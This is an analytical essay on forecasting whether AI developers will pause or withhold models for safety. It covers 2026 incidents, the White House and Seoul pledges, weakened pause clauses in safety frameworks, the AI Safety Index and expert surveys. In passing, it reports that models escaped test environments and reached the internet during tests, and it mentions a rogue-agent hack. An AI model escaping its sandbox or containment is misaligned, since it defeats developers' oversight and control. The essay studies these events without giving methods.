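|---|---|
| February | Anthropic discards three days of training |
| April | Anthropic withholds Mythos Preview and freezes its training environments |
| 2 June | President Trump orders agencies to build a framework for vetting models |
| 12 June | The government orders restrictions on Fable 5 |
| 25–26 June | OpenAI limits GPT-5.6 at the government's request |
| 20 July | OpenAI reports that it paused internal access to a model after new kinds of failure |
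| 21 July | OpenAI discloses the Hugging Face break-in |
| 28 July | Employees publish the petition |
| 30 July | Anthropic discloses three incidents of its own |
| 7 August | OpenAI slows work on Astra |
| 18 August | OpenAI announces the two-week training pause |
| 31 August | Anthropic discloses its training pauses |
| 28 September | OpenAI confirms that it has shelved GPT-6.1 Astra |

#### Stated priorities

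The petition's signatories included Anthropic's chief executive, Dario Amodei, and the chief scientists of OpenAI and Meta (Fortune, 2026), all of whom can influence a training run. OpenAI and Anthropic both endorsed it within hours (Nolan, 2026, *Anthropic pauses some AI training following rogue agent hacks*). Both companies paused some training within weeks, which Nolan (2026), in *Anthropic researcher resigns, warning that AI companies are “gambling with our lives”*, attributed partly to the petition.

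Staff pressure may also have contributed to the pause. Andrew Freedman, who runs the AI safety nonprofit Fathom, told Axios that OpenAI would have lost even more researchers without it. Altman said the company had always promised to act if its models' abilities got ahead of its safety work.

The timing weakens the case that the petition caused the pause. OpenAI restricted its models' access to tools "immediately" after the break-in, which it disclosed a week before the petition appeared. It attributed the pause to the break-in and Astra's test results, and didn't mention the petition. The break-in also helped prompt the petition, so the petition and the pause may share a cause. The petition might still have made the pause longer or easier to defend inside the company, but no public evidence shows whether it did.

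Priorities can also matter because a test result stops a launch only if somebody has decided that such a result is unacceptable. OpenAI's safety framework already required stronger safeguards for a model with "critical" hacking abilities, so an earlier decision may have determined how the company responded to Astra's results. One way to check whether priorities matter is to compare developers that received similar warnings. Axios reported that every major AI developer had disclosed recent cyber incidents, but by early September only OpenAI and Anthropic had announced training pauses. The difference could reflect priorities, or the others may have had milder incidents or paused without announcing it.

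#### Incidents and test results

Incidents and test results fit the dates best, and they also fit what the companies did. OpenAI isolated its test environments after models escaped from one, and Anthropic built a system to block escapes after its models reached the internet during tests. A company responding mainly to public opinion could have announced a general delay without fixing those faults.

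The release of GPT-6.2 Astra also fits this explanation. Within about three months, OpenAI released one Astra model, shelved the next and released a third. Differences in the models' test results explain this sequence more easily than changes in OpenAI's priorities do.

Some evidence suggests that OpenAI was not simply reacting to the break-in. Forlini reported that OpenAI told reporters its new safeguards were "not a direct reaction to Hugging Face specifically", and Astra had no part in the incident. However, a company has reasons to present its policy as forward-looking, and OpenAI's post lists the break-in first. Anthropic's interruptions in February and April came before any of the summer's public incidents, but they too followed problems, which the company had found in its own models and training.

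#### Legal and financial pressure

The government caused Fable 5's suspension and the limits on GPT-5.6, and it may have influenced the August decisions. The Fable order had shown that officials could take a model off the market within hours, which made a careless launch riskier. According to Axios, officials also briefed companies on a framework for testing models the same week OpenAI slowed Astra.

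Both companies were preparing to sell shares to the public, which would require them to disclose their risks to investors. A second break-in shortly before a share sale could have been very expensive, so even an executive who cared nothing about safety would have had a reason to pause for a few weeks.

But no known order covered Astra or the training pauses, and a White House official told Axios that OpenAI had informed the administration voluntarily. The government was also pressing the other way, with the treasury secretary arguing publicly against an American pause. Legal pressure is therefore a good explanation for June but a weaker one for August and September.

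#### What a forecaster can take from the order of events

Government action best explains the June cases, while incidents and test results best explain the August and September cases. Mythos Preview is the strongest evidence that stated priorities influence decisions. Anthropic withheld it before the petition, the executive order and any of the summer's public break-ins, although selling it would have been lucrative. Test results prompted that decision too, but another company might have released the model despite the same results.

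A new survey majority in favour of safety should barely move a forecast about the next flagship model from the 10% starting point. The forecast should be well above 10% if there was a serious incident in the previous few weeks, or if a published test result was near one of the developer's own limits. A survey could improve the forecast if it asked the people who approve releases which test results would make them hold a model back. Their answers would be much easier to compare with the next system card than a general wish for more safety.

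## Checking written pledges, which are more specific than survey answers

Written pledges should be better predictors of behavior than survey answers, because they specify who has to act and usually what they have to do. If companies keep only some of their pledges, a forecaster should put even less trust in survey answers that express a general wish for more safety.

Broken pledges cast more doubt on executives' public answers than on researchers' private ones, because a company that makes a promise at the White House has more reason to exaggerate than a researcher who fills in an anonymous form.

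### Eight promises and 30 questions

In July 2023 seven companies, including OpenAI, Anthropic and Google, made eight voluntary commitments to the White House. Eight more companies joined that September, and Apple joined in July 2024. Wang, Huang and colleagues (2025), in *Do AI Companies Make Good on Voluntary Commitments to the White House?*, scored all 16 companies on whether they had kept their commitments.

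The commitments were too loosely worded to score directly, so the researchers split them into 30 yes-or-no indicators. For example, they split the commitment on risks to society into four indicators: whether the company empowers its trust and safety teams, advances AI safety research, advances privacy, and protects children. They collected what each company had published about itself up to 31 December 2024 and ignored leaks and press reports.

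Two members of Wang and colleagues' team separately scored each of the 480 combinations of company and indicator. They agreed on 363, or 75.6%, and the whole team settled the rest. Two people answering at random, each choosing yes at about the rate found in the final scores, would have agreed on about half. The scores therefore depend a fair amount on judgement, which the team attributes partly to the wording of the commitments.

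The companies earned 256 of 480 possible points, an average of 53%. OpenAI came first with 25 points out of 30 (83%), followed by Anthropic (80%), Google (77%) and Microsoft (73%). Apple came last with 4 points (13%), though it had signed only five months before the cut-off.

| Commitment | Average score |
|---|---|
| Marking AI-generated audio and images | 92% |
| Reporting publicly on models | 64% |
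| Researching risks to society | 55% |
| Sharing information about risks | 53% |
| Red-teaming (attacking one's own models to find flaws) | 35% |
| Using AI on society's greatest challenges | 35% |
| Rewarding outsiders who report flaws | 34% |
| Protecting model weights | 17% or 23% |

Model weights are the numbers that make up a trained model, and anyone who steals them can run the model without its owner's controls. The paper gives two averages for protecting them, 17% and 23%, because it scores Palantir, a data-analysis company, at zero in the text and 100% in the detailed table. The overall average rounds to 53% with either score.

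### What a zero means

A company scored zero on an indicator if it had not done what it promised, and also if it had done so without publishing any evidence. The study therefore partly measures disclosure. Suppose a company carries out a share *t* of its promises and publishes evidence for a share *d* of those. Its score is then

*t* × *d*.

An average of 17% for protecting weights could mean that companies took 17% of the promised steps and disclosed them all, or that they took 68% and disclosed a quarter of those. The second explanation is plausible because describing security measures in detail can help a thief.

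The same problem can reverse a ranking. A company that carries out 27 of the 30 promises but publishes evidence for only 15 scores 50%. It ranks below a company that carries out only 18 but publishes evidence for all of them, which scores 60%.

Other features of the scoring raise the results. Wang and colleagues had to accept the companies' own accounts, and they gave credit for a constructive step even if the company's other conduct undercut it. Meta, for example, earned the point for protecting children by working with two child-safety organisations, although encryption on its platforms prevents the detection of some child abuse. Companies that make no audio or image models also got full credit for marking such content. Leaving out that commitment lowers the overall average from 53% to 47%. The share of promises that companies kept could therefore be higher or lower than 53%.

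The companies' commitment to publish information about their models largely avoids the disclosure problem, because a company that publishes nothing has failed to keep it. The companies earned 72 of the 112 points available on the seven indicators for this commitment, or 64%, close to the 61% of companies that met their emissions targets and reported it. OpenAI, Anthropic, Google and Meta, the four frontier developers whose results are most useful here, earned 82%.

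All 16 companies reported what their models could do, but only five reported safety evaluations. Describing a model's abilities helps to sell it, so the companies would probably have done that without a pledge.

Wang and colleagues also found that early signatories scored higher than later ones, averaging 69% for the July 2023 group and 45% for the September group. Members of the Frontier Model Forum, an industry association for developers of advanced AI, averaged 74%, compared with 41% for the rest. These two comparisons are nearly the same, because the July group consisted of the Forum's six members plus Inflection, which scored 37%. Signing early doesn't seem to have helped Inflection, so the difference probably has more to do with being a large developer than with signing early.

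The study can't show whether the commitments changed what companies did, because it has no scores from before July 2023 and no comparison with companies that didn't sign. Some of the safety work it counted may already have been under way.

### The Seoul commitments

At a summit in Seoul in May 2024, 16 companies signed the Frontier AI Safety Commitments. Nine of them had also signed at the White House. The newcomers included xAI, the French developer Mistral and China's Zhipu, now called Z.ai. All 16 promised to publish a safety framework by the next summit, held in Paris in February 2025, and not to develop or deploy a model at all if they could not keep its risks below the limits they had set.

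The promise to publish is easy to check. The Future of Life Institute's *AI Safety Index* (2026) covers nine developers, seven of which signed in Seoul. By June 2026, five of those seven had published a framework: Anthropic, OpenAI, Google DeepMind, Meta and xAI. Mistral and Z.ai still had not, 16 months after the deadline. DeepSeek and Alibaba Cloud, which had not signed, had no framework either.

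Five of the seven signatories in the Index published frameworks, but three of them, Anthropic, OpenAI and Google DeepMind, had published their first before the summit. Of the four that still had to publish one, only Meta and xAI did.

Some companies that the Index doesn't cover have frameworks. In *Anthropic's RSP v3.0*, Williams and Freund counted 12 companies with frameworks in early 2026, including Anthropic. Even if all 12 had signed in Seoul, a quarter of the signatories would still have had no framework.

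### How the pause clauses changed

Publishing a framework is easier than keeping the promises in it, especially the promise to stop if a model becomes too dangerous for the available safeguards. According to the Future of Life Institute, Anthropic, OpenAI, Google DeepMind and Meta have all weakened or dropped that promise.

| Company | Earlier promise | Later position | Reason given |
|---|---|---|---|
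| Anthropic | Pause training if the required security isn't ready | Delay only if clearly ahead, or if rivals are at least as careful | Pausing alone could let less careful developers lead |
| OpenAI | Release nothing above "medium" risk | Release more dangerous models with enough safeguards; requirements may change if a rival lacks them | Safety depends increasingly on safeguards in use |
| Google DeepMind | Put work on hold, or add other protections, if safeguards lag behind | Pause commitment "effectively voided", according to the Institute | None reported in the Index |
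| Meta | Stop developing a model that reaches "critical" risk | Weaker pause commitment, according to the Institute | None reported in the Index |

#### Anthropic

In its *Responsible Scaling Policy Version 2.2* (2025), Anthropic promised that "we will pause training" if a model in training became as capable as one that needed stronger security and that security wasn't in place. But a footnote let Anthropic lower its required safeguards if another developer passed the same danger threshold without equivalent safeguards. Anthropic would then have to acknowledge the overall risk and press the US government to act.

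The promise had therefore been conditional for some time. Williams and Freund point out that the first version, from September 2023, allowed an exception only in an "extreme emergency". Anthropic broadened the exception in the second version, in October 2024, 16 months before the change that made headlines.

That change came on 24 February 2026, when Anthropic rewrote the whole policy. The July update, *Responsible Scaling Policy Version 3.4* (2026), commits the company to delay in two situations, both involving models it calls "highly capable". The first is when Anthropic has such a model, or soon will, and has clear evidence that no competitor is close. The second is when it has strong evidence that every competitor with such a model has contained the risk of catastrophe. In that case, Anthropic must match their precautions before going ahead.

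The policy does not require a delay if rivals are close behind and at least one is careless, which may be the most likely situation. Anthropic writes that it would "strongly consider" a delay in that case. The policy also sets a very high bar for "highly capable". A model qualifies if it could replace all of Anthropic's research scientists and engineers at a competitive cost, or if AI's contribution to research has roughly doubled the pace of progress.

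Anthropic (2026) gave several reasons for the rewrite. Its tests often couldn't show whether a model had crossed a threshold, which weakened the case for asking others to act. The US government had shifted its focus to competitiveness and growth. One company might also be unable to build the strictest safeguards alone, since a report by the research organisation RAND described the highest level of security for model weights as "currently not possible". According to Firstpost, Anthropic also told Business Insider that the change reflected "heightened competition".

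These reasons amount to a conditional preference. Anthropic would like everyone to be careful but won't promise to be the only one.

The blogger thezvi reported in *Anthropic Responsible Scaling Policy v3* that many close observers thought Anthropic had broken its commitments, and that some now considered all such promises worthless. Williams and Freund also disliked the change at first, but came to see it more favourably. They had never thought a pause likely, and they preferred an honest statement of limits to a promise that Anthropic wouldn't keep. They added that the old policy gave Anthropic a reason not to admit that a model had crossed a threshold, because doing so could trigger very expensive safeguards or a pause.

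Both sides have a point, but a forecaster would count the pledge as withdrawn rather than kept or missed, because Anthropic dropped it before, by its own account, the situation it was meant for had arisen. That resembles the 31% of emissions targets that companies dropped, except that Anthropic announced and explained the change. Anthropic paused some of its training that summer even though it had already given up its promise to do so, which made the pledge's status a poor guide to whether the company would pause.

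Anthropic did keep a less expensive part of the old policy. In May 2025 it introduced the safeguards the policy required for models that might help people make chemical or biological weapons, including filters that block dangerous requests and answers. It says these safeguards came at a reasonable cost, and Williams and Freund confirm that the rewritten policy didn't lower them. Also in May 2025, however, Anthropic narrowed the security standard so that it no longer covered sophisticated insiders, such as an employee with lasting access to the systems that hold the weights. It argued that few employees could steal a model and that theft was not the main danger at that level of capability.

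Smaller rules also changed when they proved awkward. Anthropic reviewed its compliance after the first year and found that it had finished one round of tests three days late. The next version of its policy extended the interval between tests from three months to six. The company argued that the old schedule had led to rushed testing. That is plausible, and the delay was trivial, but forecasters should still allow for the chance that a company will change a rule rather than follow it.

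#### OpenAI

OpenAI's first framework, a trial version from December 2023, limited which models the company could release based on their risk. OpenAI had said it would release nothing above "medium risk", but it changed this policy in April 2025 (Fortune, 2025). It would now consider releasing a "high risk" model if it had taken steps to reduce the danger, and even a "critical risk" model if a rival had already released something similar.

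The difference is smaller than it sounds, because the 2023 limit applied to the risk that remained after safeguards. A dangerous model with strong protections could already have counted as medium. The Decoder reported that OpenAI may relax its requirements because of a rival only if overall risk doesn't increase. But OpenAI judges that itself, and the clause makes its conduct harder to predict because forecasters must also predict what its rivals will do.

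OpenAI wrote in *Our updated Preparedness Framework* (2025) that safety would increasingly depend on "having the right real-world safeguards in place" as models improved.

OpenAI soon had to apply the new rules to Astra. After deciding that the model might have reached the "critical" level for hacking, OpenAI required monitoring whenever Astra used software tools, not only in training and tests. Someone who remembered the 2023 rule only by the shorthand "nothing above medium" would have wrongly predicted that OpenAI would never release the model.

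The extra monitoring followed from the label, so the written threshold seems to have influenced what OpenAI did. The Hugging Face break-in probably contributed too. OpenAI has since announced that it will revise the framework again.

#### Google DeepMind and Meta

Under Google DeepMind's first framework, from May 2024, the company would either pause work or add protections if a model reached a warning level before its safeguards were ready, so it could have kept the promise without pausing anything. Meta's 2025 framework was stricter as written. The company would stop developing a model that reached its critical threshold and would not release one that reached the high threshold.

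The Future of Life Institute's reviewers judged that both companies had since retreated. They also criticised Meta's newer framework for narrowing the risks it covers and giving the board no power over releases. One reviewer thought every developer now believed that "strict application is not required when competitors do not apply similar practices".

The two companies may have had good reasons, but outsiders still learn less from their pledges. If a company's promise depends on what its rivals do, the company can justify either pausing or continuing, because outsiders can rarely tell how careful those rivals are.

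### The AI Safety Index

The Index is broader than a comparison of pause clauses. The summer 2026 edition uses 37 indicators in six areas: risk assessment, current harms, safety frameworks, existential safety, governance and information sharing. The Institute's staff gathered evidence up to 3 June 2026 from company documents, safety benchmarks, press reports and its questionnaire to developers. Seven outside experts then gave each company letter grades in the areas they knew best, deciding for themselves how to weight each indicator. The Institute converted the grades into points, from 0 for an F to 4.3 for an A+, and averaged them.

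| Company | Score (out of 4.3) |
|---|---|
| Anthropic | 2.66 |
| OpenAI | 2.28 |
| Google DeepMind | 2.01 |
| Meta | 1.32 |
| Z.ai | 0.88 |
| Alibaba Cloud | 0.87 |
| xAI | 0.65 |
| DeepSeek | 0.47 |
| Mistral | 0.33 |

The numerical scores are more useful than the letter grades. OpenAI has a C in the Index's summary table and a C+ in its written results, because its score of 2.28 falls just below the 2.3 that corresponds to a C+. Tiny differences in score mean little, however, so Z.ai's 0.01-point lead over Alibaba Cloud doesn't show that it is safer.

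One of the Index's main findings is that "safety rhetoric outpaces revealed behavior". The Institute says that reassuring statements by leaders at Google DeepMind, OpenAI and xAI don't match their companies' commercial conduct or positions on legislation, and it concludes that stated commitments are "an unreliable proxy for actual safety practice".

This is the reviewers' judgement, but the Index's own grades allow a rough check. The grades for safety frameworks depend mainly on what companies have written, while those for current harms depend more on how their models perform and what harm they have done. When the letter grades are converted to points, the correlation between the two sets is about 0.70, meaning that companies with stronger written policies tended to have better records.

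With only nine companies, the 95% interval runs from about 0.07 to 0.93. The same reviewers may have graded both areas, and a good impression of a company in one area could have raised its grade in the other. The "current harms" area mostly concerns everyday problems such as harmful images and chatbots' responses to people at risk of suicide, so it can't show how well a company would control a much more dangerous model.

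The correlation is compatible with the Institute's finding, because written policies may help to rank companies without showing much about how safe any of them is. No company averaged a B or higher, and the highest grade in existential safety was a D+.

### Objections to the Index

Axios pointed out that the Institute has long campaigned for strong action against catastrophic AI risk and that several of the reviewers share its concerns. The Institute says it chose the reviewers for their expertise and lack of conflicts of interest. But because it keeps individual grades confidential, outsiders can't check how closely the reviewers agreed, which they can do for the White House study.

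Companies also gain points on two of the indicators by cooperating or agreeing with the Institute. One is whether a company answered the Institute's questionnaire, and the other is whether it endorsed an October 2025 statement, organised by the Institute, that called for a ban on developing superintelligence until scientists broadly agree that it is safe. Both are among the ten indicators for information sharing. If all ten had equal weight, the two together could change a company's overall score by at most 4.3 × (1/6) × (2/10), or about 0.14 points. That could change the order of some companies near the bottom but not the order of the top four.

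The Institute did not run the White House study, so the study can serve as an independent comparison. Among the four companies that both studies cover, Wang and colleagues scored OpenAI highest, followed by Anthropic, Google and Meta. The Index ranks them in the same order, except that it puts Anthropic ahead of OpenAI. The Institute's views therefore probably didn't determine the Index's ranking, though they may have made its grades harsher.

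Mistral told Axios that the Index penalises open models, whose users can add their own safety controls. This is a fair complaint about some indicators. One covers whether a developer stops people from removing a model's safeguards through further training, which is very difficult once anyone can download the model. But a company that releases open models can still publish a safety framework, as Mistral had promised to do in Seoul.

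A more important objection for forecasting is that the Index rewards companies for what they say as well as what they do. The four companies without a safety framework still got some credit in that area for signing up to other commitments, which one reviewer called "generic". A forecaster who used the overall score to test whether statements predict conduct would partly be comparing statements with themselves. A better test compares a statement with a single indicator of conduct, such as whether outside experts tested a model before its release.

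### Which pledges companies kept

Companies tended to keep pledges that required little of them or helped their business. Reporting what a model can do and reporting safety evaluations both involve publishing a document, which outsiders can easily check. All 16 White House signatories reported what their models can do, but only five reported safety evaluations, so being easy to check wasn't enough to get a pledge kept. Some of the other 11 don't build their own large models and may have had little to evaluate, but the 11 also include Microsoft and Nvidia, which do.

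Companies also kept promises when the safeguards they required were ready and affordable, as Anthropic did with its protections against chemical and biological misuse. Four developers made some version of a promise to accept a long, expensive halt at some later date, but all four weakened it.

Companies can appear to keep vague pledges because almost any effort counts. Twelve of the 16 companies earned the White House point for advancing AI safety research, which is the indicator closest to what the surveys ask about. Only Google and Inflection earned the point for empowering trust and safety teams, which required evidence that the teams had enough resources or the authority to deal with risks. OpenAI and Anthropic, the two highest scorers overall, both missed it. The "more" safety research that a majority of survey respondents want is similarly vague, and a company can provide it without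 giving anyone the power to delay a product.

Legal requirements seem to help get safety frameworks published. The five developers with frameworks in the Index published or updated fuller versions as American and European legal deadlines approached. But a company can meet a legal duty to publish a framework by publishing a weaker one. OpenAI (2026) keeps practices that go beyond current law in its voluntary framework, where it can still change them.

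The procedure for changing a pledge is therefore worth reading as closely as the pledge itself. Anthropic's chief executive and the officer responsible for its policy can propose an amendment, and the board approves it after consulting the trust that elects most of its members. In 2025 the company promised to publish any new version before it took effect. The 2026 policy allows publication on the same day, so the public may not learn that a promise has changed until the change takes effect.

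## Turning a survey result into a forecast

Combining a survey result, a base rate and the developers' record into one number takes five steps: writing a question that can be settled, choosing a base rate, deciding how much weight to give the survey answer, updating the forecast, and checking whether the answer adds any information beyond the company's past behaviour.

### A question that can be settled

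"Will AI companies take safety seriously in 2027?" has no answer that everyone would accept. Wang and colleagues ran into this problem with the White House commitments. They recommend that future commitments specify both the goal and the evidence that would show a company had met it. A forecast question needs the same two things. For developer X, it could read:

> Between 1 January and 30 June 2027, will developer X announce that it has postponed, withheld or cancelled a flagship model, and give safety as the main reason?

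It helps to settle the awkward cases in advance. A delay the company never announced would count as "no", and so would one the government ordered, because the company didn't choose it. If the company gives two reasons for a delay without saying which mattered more, someone named beforehand should decide.

Forecasts about company promises also need clear criteria. Stan (2026) reported in *White House says AI labs will hire auditors to 'monitor model safety'* on 6 December that AI companies had agreed to hire outside safety auditors by the end of the month. A company could arguably keep that promise by hiring a firm that reads only its published documents. According to *Frontier AI Auditing* (2026), even the best outside assessments of AI lack features that are standard in older industries, such as auditors who draw extensively on non-public information. Anyone forecasting whether OpenAI will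 have an auditor by New Year should first decide whether a firm without access to such information would count.

### The base rate

The developers' record suggests that each flagship model has about a 10% chance of a publicly known safety hold. If X plans to release two flagships in the six months, the chance of at least one hold is 1 − 0.9² = 19%, or about 20%.

For a promise with a date, such as hiring an auditor, the emissions targets suggest a starting forecast of about 70% if the promise is cheap to keep. The forecast should be lower for whether every company in a group will keep such a promise. If six companies each had an independent 70% chance of keeping it, the chance that all six would do so is about 12%.

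### How much the answer should count

The *likelihood ratio* of an answer is how much more probable the answer is if the event will happen than if it won't. If *p* is the starting forecast, the odds are *p*/(1 − *p*), and

new odds = old odds × likelihood ratio.

The percentages in this example are invented. Suppose 95% of developers that will withhold a model say in a survey that safety is a top priority, but so do 85% of developers that won't. That answer then multiplies the odds that a developer will withhold a model by 0.95/0.85, or about 1.12. A forecast of 20% (odds of 0.25) would rise to about 22% (odds of 0.28).

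Now suppose X tells investors in a securities filing that it will not sell its next model until a named outside tester has reported, and that its revenue forecast allows for a two-month delay. Misleading investors can be illegal, so a company that planned to launch regardless would have good reason not to say this. If 40% of developers that will withhold a model make such a statement and 10% of the others do, the ratio is 4 and the forecast rises to 50%.

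| What the forecaster learns about X | Share of those that will withhold | Share of those that won't | Ratio | Forecast, from 20% |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| It says safety is a top priority | 95% | 85% | 1.12 | 22% |
| It does not say so | 5% | 15% | 0.33 | 8% |
| It makes the statement to investors | 40% | 10% | 4 | 50% |
| It makes no such statement | 60% | 90% | 0.67 | 14% |

Declining to call safety a top priority changes the forecast far more than agreeing does, because so few developers would decline.

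Forecasters have to guess these ratios, since nobody has surveyed enough developers before enough decisions to measure them. A forecaster can check a guess by imagining 20 developers that will launch whatever happens and estimating how many would still tell a surveyor that safety is a top priority. The example assumes 17. If 12 seems more realistic, the ratio is about 1.6 and the forecast becomes 28%. A forecaster who can't choose between 12 and 17 should give the range of forecasts.

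### Why near-universal agreement carries little information

Suppose 20 of 100 developers will withhold a model, and 98 of the 100 say that safety is a top priority. Even if all 20 are among the 98, they make up only 20.4% of that group. Learning that a developer gave this answer can therefore raise the estimated chance that it will withhold a model from 20% to at most 20.4%. If only 40 developers had given this answer, the estimate could have risen to as much as 50%.

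If a share *m* of developers give an answer, that answer can raise a forecast of *p* to at most *p*/*m*, however sincere the developers are. Surveyors who want to help forecasters should therefore look for questions that divide developers, since an answer that 98% of them give can barely raise the forecast.

An industry-wide survey result, such as the finding that 70% of researchers want safety research prioritized more, can't help a forecaster tell a cautious developer from a careless one, because the result is the same for every company.

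### Checking against past behaviour

A survey answer can have a likelihood ratio well above 1 and still add nothing to a forecast that already uses the developer's record. Suppose, again with invented numbers, that 100 developers have withheld a model before and 100 have not. Over the next year, 40 of the first group and 10 of the second withhold one. In an earlier survey, 80% of the first group and 20% of the second promised to withhold any unsafe model. Within each group, the developers that promised were no more likely to withhold a model than those that didn't.

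Of the 50 developers that withheld a model, 34 (68%) had made the promise, compared with 66 (44%) of the 150 that did not withhold one, so the promise appears to have a likelihood ratio of about 1.55. But a forecaster who knows that X has withheld a model before should already put the probability that it will do so again at 40%, and should keep it there when X makes the promise. Multiplying the odds by 1.55 would count X's record twice and raise the forecast to 51%.

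The remedy is to estimate the ratio among companies with similar records. With nine frontier developers, each group may have only two or three companies, so the estimate will be rough. When in doubt, a forecaster should assume that a general statement adds no information beyond a company's known record.

### What experts endorsed and what developers did

Most surveys of AI researchers ask about safety in general, which makes the answers hard to compare with what developers do. *Towards best practices in AGI safety and governance* (Schuett, Dreksler and colleagues, 2023) instead asked about 50 specific practices. The survey went to 92 experts in the spring of 2023, and 51 replied (55%). Of these, 25 worked at "AGI labs", the survey's term for a group that included OpenAI, Google DeepMind, Anthropic, Microsoft and Meta.

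The team chose respondents for their expertise in AI safety and governance, so the results don't represent AI researchers in general. But they should predict developers' conduct better than most surveys do, because about half the respondents worked for developers and the statements specified what developers should do. On average, 85% of respondents agreed with each statement, and 4.5% of ratings expressed disagreement.

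The table compares some of these practices with what developers had done by 2026. Most of the evidence comes from the Future of Life Institute's Index of nine developers, but the staffing estimate and the information on training pauses come from the companies' wider record.

| Practice | Experts who agreed | Position in 2026 |
|---|---|---|
| Test models for dangerous capabilities | 98% | Five of nine described such tests |
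| Commission third-party audits before release | 98% | Four of nine named outside testers; none mentioned an independent review of its own safety tests |
| Have a significant fraction of staff work on safety | 96% | Roughly 3.4% of staff at four developers |
| Reward outsiders who report flaws | 94% | Five of nine, but xAI's scheme excludes its models' behaviour |
| Pause development if a model is dangerous enough | 92% | Four weakened their pledges; two paused some training |
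| Share security information with each other | 92% | Four of nine had signed an agreement to do so |
| Commission third-party audits of governance | 86% | Anthropic had committed to outside audits; Illinois will require yearly ones from 2028 |
| Treat internal use like a public release | 78% | Meta finished outside tests before broad internal use, OpenAI afterwards |
| Notify a government before release | 73% | OpenAI and Anthropic gave government institutes early access |

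The experts' support for a practice only weakly predicts how widely developers adopted it. Two leading developers gave governments early access to their models, although this practice had the least support in the table. None of the nine developers mentioned an independent review of its safety tests, which is arguably part of the third-party auditing that 98% endorsed.

#### What counts as an audit

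Third-party audits could count as a success or a failure for the survey, depending on how "audit" is defined. Anthropic, OpenAI, Google DeepMind and Meta all named outside organisations that had tested their models before release. xAI told the Future of Life Institute (2025) that it had also commissioned outside tests, but did not name the testers. If any outside testing counts as an audit, the leading developers had adopted the practice.

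The Institute also looked for outside experts who checked, as an auditor usually would, whether a developer's own safety tests were accurate and fairly interpreted. It found no mention of this at any of the nine developers. The outside testing also had limits. OpenAI told the Institute that the longest continuous access it gave any tester was between two and three weeks, and that it had the final say over what its system cards included. Testers can publish more detailed work, but if it concerns the period before release, it must first go through what OpenAI calls "confidentiality and accuracy review".

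Schuett and colleagues suspect that their abstract wording raised the level of agreement. They didn't specify when companies should adopt each practice, so some respondents may have been thinking of the following year and others of a time much closer to AGI. They also didn't ask whether respondents would still want an audit if it delayed a launch by two months.

#### Testing before internal use

Outside testing before release can come too late if the company's own staff already use the model widely. Apollo Research's *Embedded Evaluators are necessary for meaningful external testing* (2026) argues that tests on a finished model could not have caught problems like the Hugging Face break-in, which arose much earlier in development. Apollo tests models for developers and wants to place its own evaluators inside their companies, so it has a commercial interest in this argument. But OpenAI told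 the Institute that outside testers of GPT-5.5 finished only after broad internal use had begun, which supports Apollo's argument.

Meta answered that its outside tests came first. The Institute's summary omits this answer and describes OpenAI as the only company to disclose the timing. Because the two companies' answers differed and the rest gave none, 78% support among experts was little help in predicting what any particular developer would do.

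Practice began to change in the autumn. *Embedded Assessments for Frontier AI*, from GovAI, which also ran the 2023 survey, reports that chief executives had committed to hosting evaluators with access similar to an employee's. In September, OpenAI published principles for outside assessors that include time to fix problems before publication (Constantin, 2026, *OpenAI sets out what safety assessors should test*).

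The summer's incidents are a more likely cause of this change than an expert opinion more than three years old. A proposal by Demis Hassabis, Google DeepMind's chief executive, may also have contributed. Rubio-Licht (2026), in *What AI labs' safety pledges still don't solve*, reported that Anthropic, Google and OpenAI were discussing a body to test models before release. The talks grew out of a July essay in which Hassabis suggested modelling the body on the one that oversees American stockbrokers. His essay was a much better sign of what might follow than a general statement of concern, because it described a particular institution and he could help create it.

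Adopting a practice doesn't guarantee that it will work. *This is how evaluators test if an AI model is safe* (Huo, 2026) described doubts about the science of outside evaluation and the evaluators' independence. *Can independent AI auditors keep up with frontier AI development?* (Krywko) reported that AI systems were changing faster than the methods for evaluating them. A company could hire an auditor on time and learn nothing useful, which would be a case of means–ends decoupling.

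#### Would past behaviour have done as well?

A forecaster could have predicted much of the table without the survey. Schuett and colleagues based some of the survey's statements on what developers already did or planned. In 2023 OpenAI, Google DeepMind and Anthropic all used red-teaming. OpenAI had also brought in an outside group to test GPT-4 and announced plans for third-party audits. Someone who expected these companies to carry on as they were would have been right about outside testing at all three.

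Differences between groups of respondents may be more useful than the overall majorities. On a scale from −2 (strongly disagree) to 2 (strongly agree), AGI lab staff rated pausing 1.4 on average, compared with 1.9 among everyone else, even though they were more supportive than academics across all 50 practices. With only 25 lab respondents, the difference on pausing was not statistically significant, but it was consistent with what developers did, since pausing was the promise that four of them later weakened.

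### Do the most worried leaders run the most careful companies?

A survey or interview might still help rank companies even if it can't predict what any one company will do. The Institute's Index summarises what each company's leaders have said about extreme risks, so readers can rank the companies by stated concern and compare that ranking with their overall scores.

| Company | What its leaders have said | Order by concern | Order in the Index | Risk assessment grade |
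|---|---|---|---|---|
| Anthropic | Dario Amodei puts the chance of catastrophe at roughly 25% | 1 | 1 | C+ |
| xAI | Elon Musk told jurors that AI "could kill us all" | 2 | 7 | D− |
| Google DeepMind | Demis Hassabis compares the risks to climate change; Google's own chief executive stresses the benefits | 3 | 3 | C+ |
| OpenAI | Sam Altman once warned of extinction but has become more optimistic | 4 | 2 | C+ |
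| Z.ai | Its chief executive signed the call for a ban on superintelligence | 5 | 5 | F |
| Meta | Leaders used to play down extreme risks but now discuss them more | 6 | 4 | D+ |
| DeepSeek | A researcher warned of "dangerous" effects on society; its chief executive rarely speaks in public | 7 | 8 | F |
| Alibaba Cloud | Leaders rarely discuss the subject | 8 | 6 | F |
| Mistral | Arthur Mensch says warnings are often "distraction tactics" | 9 | 9 | F |

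Anthropic and Mistral fit the idea that concern predicts conduct, but xAI does not. Nine companies make 36 pairs, and in 28 of them the company with the more worried leaders also has the higher score. If the scores were assigned at random, 18 pairs would match this pattern on average, and 28 or more would match about 2% of the time. xAI is in five of the eight pairs that don't match.

That result may be weaker than it looks, because the order by concern is a judgement, and someone who already knows the scores can easily lean towards the result they expect. xAI's position, for example, depends on whose statements count. The Institute notes that the company itself does not discuss extreme risks in public, even though Musk does. Counting only the company's own statements would move xAI down to about seventh place and raise the number of matching pairs to 31. In a fairer test, several people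 would rank the statements without seeing the company names or the scores.

The overall score also rewards statements, including how openly leaders discuss extreme risks. The risk assessment grades mostly avoid this problem because they are based on tests that companies have carried out. Nine pairs of companies have the same risk assessment grade, and in 23 of the other 27 pairs, the order by concern matches the order by grade.

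The match could have another cause. Companies with the most capable models have more to worry about, more to test and more money for testing, so a forecaster might get much the same order by ranking the companies on their models' abilities. A lack of public statements can also mislead. According to Reuters, the Chinese government told DeepSeek not to speak to the media without approval, so its chief executive may be more worried than his public record suggests.

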